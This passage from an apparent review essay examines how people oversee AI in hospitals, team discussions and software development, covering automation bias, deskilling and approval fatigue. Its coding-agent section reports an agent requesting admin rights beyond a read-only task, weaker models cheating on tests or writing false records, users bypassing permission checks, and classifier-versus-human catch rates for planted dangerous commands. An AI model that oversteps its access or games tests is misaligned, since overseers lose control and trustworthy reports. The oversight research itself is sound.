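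An early failure sharply reduced students' trust, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. Their checking remained thorough even so, and a manager who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the failure no longer affected them. They looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not met a failure.

Checking the readings did not always help, either. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these could not recall the readings correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". So if a hospital log shows that a doctor opened a patient's chart before accepting an AI recommendation, that is weak evidence that she considered what was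 in the chart.

These experiments compare practice with warnings more directly than the Pakistani trial does, because their comparison groups received the same warning without the failures, and the results support practice. But the participants were students at a simulator, and in Reichenbach's experiment the second failure came within about two hours of the first. The published results focus on wrong advice and do not show whether people who had experienced failures also rejected more correct diagnoses.

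### A warning that changes from case to case

Another approach is to help physicians while they are deciding. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again put serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating shown was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

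Physicians who saw these traffic-light signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals could direct physicians' attention to the recommendations that most needed it, whereas Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which made no detectable difference, appeared with every instruction.

The result may overstate how well the method works, though. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and these may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green despite the error. Physicians may also have followed the light instead of ChatGPT without thinking harder about the patient, which would improve their scores but not their judgement.

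### Who gives the first opinion

A hospital can also decide whether the physician or the AI analyses a case first. This is part of role clarity, because committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's is a different job from reviewing the AI's diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two arrangements in a trial of 70 US physicians using a customised version of GPT-4.

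In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with the help of conventional resources such as medical databases, then entered their answers into the system and could revise them. The system was designed to summarize where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Both groups were told that its output might contain errors.

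| Who produced the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who saw it second both did better than physicians using conventional resources, but neither group clearly did better than the other overall (p = .22) or than the AI alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first group scored 8.9% higher than the second (p = .026).

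The 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so part of their improvement may come from having a second look. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from an ordinary language model, and Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the difference. Experience may also have contributed, since about 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

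After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's recommendations, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the recommendations had made them more confident, probably including some whose scores had fallen.

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, but the AI's often wasn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases but only 3% of first-opinion cases. The model seems to have adapted its analysis to the physician's answer, although it was instructed to disregard it. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Giving the system only the patient's details at first, then adding the physician's diagnosis later, would remove the cause.

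Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians who see the AI's opinion first are influenced in the same way. Their trial can't show how dangerous this is, because they did not insert errors into the advice. One physician did catch and correct an error when the system described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever. A fuller test would combine their two arrangements with the deliberate errors used in the Pakistani trial, since seeing the AI's opinion first could be better when it is right but worse when it is wrong.

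Asking the physician to answer first has another possible advantage, which a one-hour session cannot measure. It keeps her practising diagnosis.

### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill in routine care. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

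Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction.

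The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* quotes a commentary that calls this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. That is too strong for a comparison of two periods without a control group, because something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although adjusting for age and sex made the estimated fall slightly larger.

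In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, raises further objections. The study does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. It also does not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal, and they find fewer if they hurry. The overall detection rate without AI was 25.7%, well below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who start with a higher detection rate.

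Other measures give weaker evidence of harm. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop could be due to chance (p = .071). Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and eight cancers, compared with six before. There were too few cancers to rule out a harmful effect, but the study does not show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

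Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have changed how they searched. Zhou cites a study in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when a detection system was on. If doctors carry that habit into days without AI, reminding them to search the whole image might help more than retraining them. New doctors who learn with AI from the start, and programmers who learn with coding assistants, face a different risk because they may never acquire the skill.

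A study by Okumura and colleagues provides contrary evidence, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". Whether using AI makes doctors worse at working without it remains an open question, and the answer affects how researchers measure the benefits of AI. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points compared with examinations without it. If doctors who use AI perform worse when it is off, some of that apparent benefit comes from a weaker comparison group.

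Hospitals can watch for a decline before this question is settled. Zhou's unit already reports each doctor's detection rate and withdrawal time, and helps those with lower detection rates. A hospital that uses AI could do some examinations without it and report those results separately, since a good average with AI may not show how doctors perform when the system is unavailable.

### Rehearsing AI errors in simulation

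In October 2026, Shaikh and Eppich proposed that hospitals use simulation to expose clinicians to AI errors without risk to patients, observe how their trust changes and train them to override bad recommendations. Before the exercise, a trainer would explain the system's role and known limits. The system should respond and fail as real clinical systems do, instead of behaving like an ideal colleague. For example, a simulated patient might deteriorate while the team follows a faulty recommendation.

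In the team discussion afterwards, the trainer would ask how people responded to the wrong advice, and whether the team used or ignored what the AI contributed. Shaikh and Eppich also want clinicians to practise asking for information the system holds, because people tend to have only brief, task-focused exchanges with an AI teammate. Most trainers would need training themselves, since they have learned to run scenarios and discussions about human teams.

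The Berlin experiments support the first half of this proposal. The discussion might add something those experiments lacked, because a clinician who learns why she followed a wrong recommendation may recognise a different error later. But she first has to admit to colleagues that she followed it. If she expects ridicule, she may claim she had doubts all along, and then nobody learns why the advice was convincing. Psychological safety could therefore matter more in the discussion than at the moment of the error, though none of these training experiments measured it.

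Simulation also has to avoid teaching clinicians that AI is wrong more often than it is. Suppose practice leads clinicians to reject and correct an extra 20% of wrong advice, but also to reject an extra 2% of right advice. If the system is right 85% of the time, they gain 3 percentage points of accuracy and lose 1.7. If it is right 95% of the time, they gain only 1 point and lose 1.9. Scenarios should therefore include plenty of correct advice, and trainers should count how often clinicians reject it.

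Some medical schools have begun to combine instruction about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

Nobody yet knows whether such training carries over to the ward, where errors come without warning among many correct recommendations. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow trainees from simulation into practice. A hospital could randomly assign staff to rehearsal, an ordinary course or no extra training, then record for several months how often each group accepts wrong advice and rejects correct advice.

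## Discussion groups with an AI member

When an AI system posts messages in a group's discussion, it may change how freely people talk to each other as well as what they know. Two recent experiments measured psychological safety in such groups. In one, the researchers hid that some members were AI. In the other, everyone knew about the AI, and three senior members disagreed with one junior member.

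### Groups that did not know they had an AI member

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited 905 people online and placed them in 572 groups of three, which talked by text for ten minutes. Some groups had only human members, while others included one or two AI agents. Participants were not told about the AI agents until the study ended, and every member appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

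Each group worked on one of three tasks. The analytical task was to rank salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash in a freezing wilderness, and experts had supplied a correct ranking. The ethical task was to decide whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or several pedestrians. The creative task was to think up a film plot. Each participant did the task alone before and after the discussion, so the researchers could measure how much they improved.

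Each agent had one of two styles. Supportive agents encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while contrarian agents questioned assumptions and argued for alternatives. Groups with two agents had two of the same style or one of each. About every 25 seconds, an agent had a 50% chance of posting a message, which comes to around 12 messages per discussion. The agents wrote casually and made occasional mistakes, as people do.

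Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether each of the other two members was a person or an AI. Participants recognised the AI members 30.8% of the time, but they also mistook 27.6% of the human members for AI. They could hardly tell the two apart, even after the question had alerted them that a member might be an AI.

### Less psychological safety but better rankings

Participants rated their groups on Edmondson's seven statements about psychological safety. Psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups with one contrarian agent than in all-human groups (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.01), and 0.88 lower in groups with two. Supportive agents made no clear difference.

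Two raters who did not know which groups contained AI also scored the quality of the discussions. Groups of two people and a supportive agent scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than all-human groups, and groups of two people and a contrarian agent scored 0.86 lower.

But in the analytical task, people who had talked with one contrarian agent improved their rankings more than people in all-human groups, by 0.85 standard deviations (0.50 to 1.19). People who had talked with two supportive agents also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. Neither style clearly changed performance in the other two tasks.

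Yan and colleagues think disagreement helps people solve a problem that has a right answer but makes the group less comfortable. That trade-off doesn't explain why two supportive agents also helped. The information the agents had may have mattered more than how they behaved. The survival exercise has been used since at least 1987, so the expert ranking may have been in the language model's training data, and people could have learned it from either kind of agent.

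The trade-off may also combine results from different tasks. The statistical model estimates a separate effect for each task, and the published coefficients for the fall in psychological safety appear to cover only the creative task. If so, they do not show that the same groups felt less safe and improved their rankings more.

If both happened in the same groups, those groups did not need psychological safety to succeed at this task. But the participants were strangers who talked for ten minutes with little at stake. Colleagues who feel attacked in one meeting may say less in the next, and a single-meeting experiment can't detect that.

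It is also unclear why people felt less safe. The contrarian agents not only disagreed but also used more negative and moralising language than human members did. However, the wording of their messages accounted for little of the fall in safety. Yan and colleagues suggest that the timing of the messages or the way the agents took turns may have mattered, but they did not measure either.

### An AI that passes on a junior member's objections

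In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to use AI to protect people who disagree. They divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide together whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone ultimately received the same pay.

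The groups had 20 minutes to decide by text whom to promote to team leader or which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, so each junior disagreed with three people who had more power.

Each group held one discussion without AI and one with an AI agent that was labelled as AI in the chat. In half the groups, the agent posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this relay, so they could not tell whether an objection came from the agent itself or from the junior.

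Juniors felt least safe with the relay, although Lee and colleagues had expected them to feel safest with it because it hid even the fact that anyone in the group disagreed.

| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
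| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Seniors' ratings of psychological safety hardly changed, but ratings fell among the 12 juniors who had the relay. The regression, which accounts for each person's answers after both discussions, estimates the fall at 1.40 points, with a standard error of 0.28. Although the group was small, a fall this large is hard to attribute to chance.

The evidence that the relay increased participation is weaker. Juniors with the relay typed more but sent about as many messages, and the increase in typing was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

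### Why the relay backfired

The seniors found the agent easy to dismiss. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This hurt nobody's feelings when the software had generated the counterargument itself, but when it was relaying the junior's message, she watched them brush aside her own opinion. They may even have been blunter than if she had spoken, since people feel less need to be polite to software.

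A junior who used the relay also could not get credit for a good argument or easily defend it as her own. One junior complained that the agent had made an idea sound too formal. Another found it hard to make a point at the right time, because the agent posted only after eight messages. Juniors had to decide what to tell the agent while following the main discussion. One wondered who would be accountable if a relayed argument changed the decision: "is that my responsibility or its responsibility?"

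The relay hid who was disagreeing, but it did not make the seniors more willing to listen. In the intensive-care teams, by contrast, clinicians spoke for themselves when they disagreed and could cite a ventilator's data as evidence, so colleagues had a person to answer.

### Why the counterarguments alone worked better

When the agent only produced its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied than without AI, but they felt no safer. The agent was also arguing against the majority's choice, and one junior said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out".

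The counterarguments made the discussion more comfortable for juniors but barely increased their power. The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time across the experiment. The tasks had no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether the agent improved anyone's judgement.

Lee's agent and Yan's contrarian agents both disagreed with people, but only Yan's clearly reduced psychological safety without a relay. The label could explain this, because an objection from a machine may feel less like a personal attack than one that seems to come from a person. But Lee's agent also posted less often, acknowledged the other side's view before objecting, and mostly challenged the people with power. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to give groups the same contrarian messages and tell only half of them that an AI wrote them.

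A label that makes criticism less threatening may also make it easier to ignore. Lee and colleagues suggest that groups should respond to each counterargument before they finalize a decision, for example with a short reply from every member. If the senior members had to explain why they rejected an objection, they would at least have to consider it. The researchers did not test this in the experiment.

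### Whether to call an AI system a teammate

Perhaps the seniors would have paid more attention to an AI they thought of as a colleague. Researchers disagree about whether "colleague" is a good description of AI. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a human-factors forum, summarises the dispute. Some researchers say machines cannot be teammates because they lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. Others reply that search-and-rescue teams include dogs, which also lack human abilities.

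People also disagree about whether it is useful to think of an AI system as a teammate. Those who do may listen to it and share information with it, which helped drone teams when their autonomous pilot misunderstood something. But they may also expect it to take responsibility, which it cannot do. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says, "When we say 'partner', we anthropomorphize AI and that's a mistake". He would treat AI as a powerful tool.

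*Cracking the Case Together* (2026) supports the first side. People who saw the AI as a teammate or colleague felt that the team was more cohesive, and their conversations were more collaborative and positive. However, people may come to see an AI as a teammate because the work is going well. To measure the effect of calling an AI a teammate, researchers have to assign that label themselves.

*What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026) reports a survey and two experiments. The survey covered 751 US employees who used AI at least weekly. Those who saw the AI as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it, which the researchers divided into agency (the ability to plan and pursue goals) and conscious experience (the ability to feel). Employees who attributed more agency to the AI also found it more useful and easier to use.

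In the experiments, students read about a newcomer joining their team. In the first experiment, students rated an AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was introduced as a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was introduced as "support", a difference that could be due to chance (p = .062). In the second, with 505 students, calling the AI a "teammate" rather than a "tool" led students to attribute more agency and more conscious experience to it.

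But the label also had a cost:

| Students' view of the AI | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Remaining direct effect of "teammate" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact with it | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums exclude any effect through perceived conscious experience, but they suggest that the word "teammate" did not make students more willing to work with the AI overall, and may have made them slightly less willing. One possible reason is that students who imagine an AI teammate worry about their jobs.

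The researchers recommend "support" as a compromise, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool". The students read a description of the AI but never worked with it. A word that made people more willing to use AI might not help them judge when the AI was wrong.

### Who owns the decision

Group members can also disagree about how far a decision belongs to the people, the AI or both. Zercher, Jussupow and Heinzl (2025) studied this decisional ownership in *Team Climate in Team-AI Collaboration*, with 85 people in 35 teams that each made a decision together with a generative AI system.

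Team climate was better when people owned the decision. Ownership by the AI had a slightly negative, non-significant effect overall, but it improved the climate when people perceived the AI as a teammate. Shared decisions therefore seem to suit people who already accept the AI as a team member. The students' reactions to the label suggest that an organisation can't produce that acceptance just by announcing it.

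A pleasant climate also does not determine who is accountable for a decision. If a team and its AI system jointly choose a supplier that goes bankrupt, the company can hold only the people accountable. The team may have been happy to share the decision with the AI, but a person on the team still had to check the AI's reasoning.

### Who checks an AI employee's work

Some companies go further than calling AI agents teammates and give them job titles. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a company that named its agent Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

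In an experiment, 813 of these managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, it did:

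| Outcome in that subgroup | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | About 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their flags that marked real errors. Managers lost money if they asked for another review after catching most of the errors. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the managers checked less carefully themselves and left more of the checking to others. A second reviewer can help, but in Skitka's experiments two people caught no more of an automated aid's errors than one.

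In this subgroup, managers shifted some responsibility to the machine, whereas in the Patriot case one officer nearly took the blame for a failure of the whole system. Both can happen to the same person. A manager who feels less responsible before an error may check less, and her employer may still hold her responsible afterwards.

This result may be unreliable. If the 23% also holds for the 813 managers, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people, about 60 for each description. The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had supposedly been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked less because the AI seemed more established.

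BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports an 18% fall in errors identified but does not mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. A manager who read only the summary would think the evidence was much stronger than it is.

There is little evidence that calling AI a "teammate" or "employee" improves anyone's work with it, and some evidence that the label can weaken checking of the AI's output when a company has made it part of its structure. Avoiding the label would not by itself make roles clear, because a company can call its AI a tool and still leave everyone unsure who has to check its output. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, which would help whatever the company calls the agent.

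### Criticising an AI and criticising a colleague

Etzioni also points out that people have to consider a human partner's feelings but not an AI's. If he is right, people should find it easier to tell an AI that it is wrong. Lee's seniors, for example, had no trouble disregarding one.

This need not conflict with the results for the students who followed Skitka's faulty aid and the nursing students who followed misleading predictions. Those students mostly failed to notice the errors, and an AI's lack of feelings does not help people notice them. People in a meeting can often see that an AI's idea is poor, but they cannot tell from a risk score alone whether it is wrong.

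People can also criticise an AI freely and still use it poorly. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams a hidden-profile task, in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine what they know. Suppose all three members of a team know the same two advantages of supplier A, and each knows a different advantage of supplier B. Each member knows more advantages of A, but together they know three of B and only two of A. Teams often miss the better option because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

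Some of these teams had only human members. Others worked with a ChatGPT-based system that had either all the relevant facts or, like the people, only some of them. Teams whose AI had all the facts made more accurate decisions than all-human teams. When the AI had only some of the facts, teams tended to mistrust and criticise it, and they did no better than all-human teams. That AI could still have the one fact that nobody else had, so a team that dismissed it could miss that fact.

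The other complication is that a person may have contributed to the AI's output or be relying on it. Lee's seniors thought they were ignoring software, but some of the messages came from the junior. The nurse who refused to follow a sepsis alert had to argue with the charge nurse, who was relying on it. People may find an AI easy to criticise only when nobody in the room has a stake in its output.

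An experiment could test these explanations together. Teams would discuss the same set of proposals, some sound and some with an error, and the researchers would attribute each proposal to an AI, a junior colleague or a senior colleague. In some of the AI cases, a senior colleague would already have endorsed the proposal. Some errors would be obvious, but people could find others only by checking a separate document.

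If people hold back mainly to avoid embarrassing or offending a colleague, they should object to the AI's obvious errors more often than to the senior colleague's, and this difference should shrink once a senior colleague has endorsed the AI's proposal. The source should matter much less for the hidden errors, because few people would notice them. The researchers would also have to count objections to the sound proposals.

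## Software developers supervising coding agents

A coding agent acts by itself, whereas a hospital risk score gives advice to a nurse, who then decides what to do. When a developer asks the agent to fix a fault in a login page, for example, it reads the existing code, changes it, runs commands and tests, and continues until it has finished or needs help. Anthropic reports that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

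### The developer's new job

A developer who works with an agent decides what it should do, which actions it may take without asking, and whether the result is good enough to use. The developer is still responsible if the code fails.

Granting permissions can require more knowledge than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. The request was clear and sounded harmless, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mistake. A person could have caught it only by noticing the role's name in a command and knowing what that role allowed.

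Responsibility for reviewing code also becomes less clear. Developers usually submit their changes as a pull request, a bundle of code that a colleague reads before it joins the main program. The reviewer can ask the developer who submitted the code why it was written that way, but she may not know if an agent wrote it. She may assume that the reviewer will read it closely, while the reviewer assumes that she already has. In Skitka's study, pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone, which is a reason to doubt that two people relying on each other in this way will check the code as well as one careful reader would.

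The amount of code also grows. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and return finished pull requests for review by morning. Anthropic says that business users who let an automated check approve the agent's actions submit about 25% more pull requests. If their colleagues have no extra review time, each request gets about 20% less.

Another AI system can do some of the reviewing. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them take over work in which a weaker model had cheated on software tests or written a false record. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed between 64% and 98% of these cases. A team that uses an AI reviewer therefore still has to decide when the reviewer's approval is enough.

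Anthropic sets the default for whether Claude Code may act, an employer's administrator can impose a different one, and a developer can switch between modes. In automatic mode, a classifier (a second AI system) allows or blocks each action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

These settings don't cover what a colleague should do about somebody else's agent. A junior tester who sees an agent deleting shared data may not know whether she is allowed to stop it. Even if she knows she is allowed, she may hesitate to ruin a senior developer's overnight job, because the deletion could be a planned clean-up.

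### What experienced users do differently

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also let it proceed without asking. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic compared how new and experienced users supervised it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the main figures:

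| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40%, after roughly 750 sessions |
| Work steps in which the user interrupted the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a difference in how they supervise. New users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

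Anthropic thinks the gradual increase in automatic approval suggests that people build trust over time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, also gives a simpler possible explanation: the product asked for manual approval by default, and some people may have wanted more independence from the start but taken a while to change the settings.

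Who keeps using the tool could matter as well. People whose agent damaged their code in the first week probably stopped before using it 750 times. The experienced group would then contain a larger share of satisfied users even if nobody's trust had changed. Following the same people from their first session would avoid this problem.

### Learned trust or complacency

The increase in interruptions is mild evidence against complacency, since a complacent user would presumably stop watching. But interruptions only help if they come in time and for good reasons, and stopping an agent after it has deleted a database still counts as an interruption.

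Anthropic's later data are less reassuring. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission requests.

An acceptance rate like that one doesn't show whether people rejected the right things. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

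Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands were dangerous on their face, so the testers who approved them had probably stopped reading, though a long run of safe requests is a good reason to expect the next one to be safe. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the lower rate may be because people who clicked through quickly reached the fiftieth request more often.

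The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making automatic mode the default. It does not report how often the classifier blocks safe commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

The same results suggest that a second check by these testers would have added little. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

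Developers approve plans less readily than other requests. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them may have changed their minds about what they wanted. But a plan covers something developers care about and can judge, and they are asked to approve one once per task instead of dozens of times a day. A company that wants people to use their judgement could ask them fewer and bigger questions.

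Usage data could distinguish learned trust from complacency better if a company combined them with information about which actions were wrong:

| What to measure | Learned trust | Complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each request | Longer for risky commands | About the same for all |
| Dangerous commands planted in real work, with no real effect | Experienced users catch at least as many as new users | Experienced users catch fewer |
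| Interruptions | Mostly before harm, when the agent is wrong | Mostly after harm, or unrelated to errors |
| Behaviour after an update | More checking until users know the new version | No change |

Lee and See's idea of specificity, that trust can differ between a system's functions, applies to coding agents. A developer may have good reason to trust an agent to rename variables but none to trust it with customer records. A single approval rate covering both tasks doesn't show this difference.

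Such data will now be harder to interpret because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic mode the default for individual and small-team plans. A user who never approves an action may only have left the settings alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes important changes to live systems, but they will have less practice at this, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

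The old arrangement was not necessarily safer. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Someone who reviews an agent's code has to understand it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. These programmers were learning a new skill, unlike the Polish endoscopists, who may have lost one they already had.

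The study included 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. One was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle the missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

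The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .01). It was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

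People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think these people learned to debug by doing so, which would explain why the gap between them and people with AI was largest in debugging. Teams that use AI to avoid errors may also remove the practice that teaches people to recognise them.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

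| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
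| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Having the assistant write code did not rule out learning, since the two people in the highest-scoring group had it write code and then asked questions about the result.

But people chose these approaches themselves. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, and the groups are tiny. A manager who told everyone to ask follow-up questions might get a much smaller benefit. To find out, researchers would have to tell some people to use the assistant that way and let others use it as they liked.

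The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. No one had to review faulty AI code, although the debugging questions come close to that. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with a chat assistant, because users need to ask an agent fewer questions. That is plausible, but a developer who no longer writes Trio code may also need to know less about Trio's details and more about how to test the code.

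In their first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. When a company asks developers to practise by hand, some may likewise use AI without the company knowing.

### When a better version makes the team worse

What developers learn about where an agent fails may soon be out of date. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August 2026, it recommended the mode for long tasks with Claude Opus 5. By November, Wu and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5.5.

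Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when a more accurate version of an AI system makes mistakes that the previous version didn't. In their online game, also described in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players could accept the advice or give up the chance of a reward to get a perfect answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice.

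Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all its answers earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To earn money, players had to learn where it failed. For instance, it might be wrong only about blue squares.

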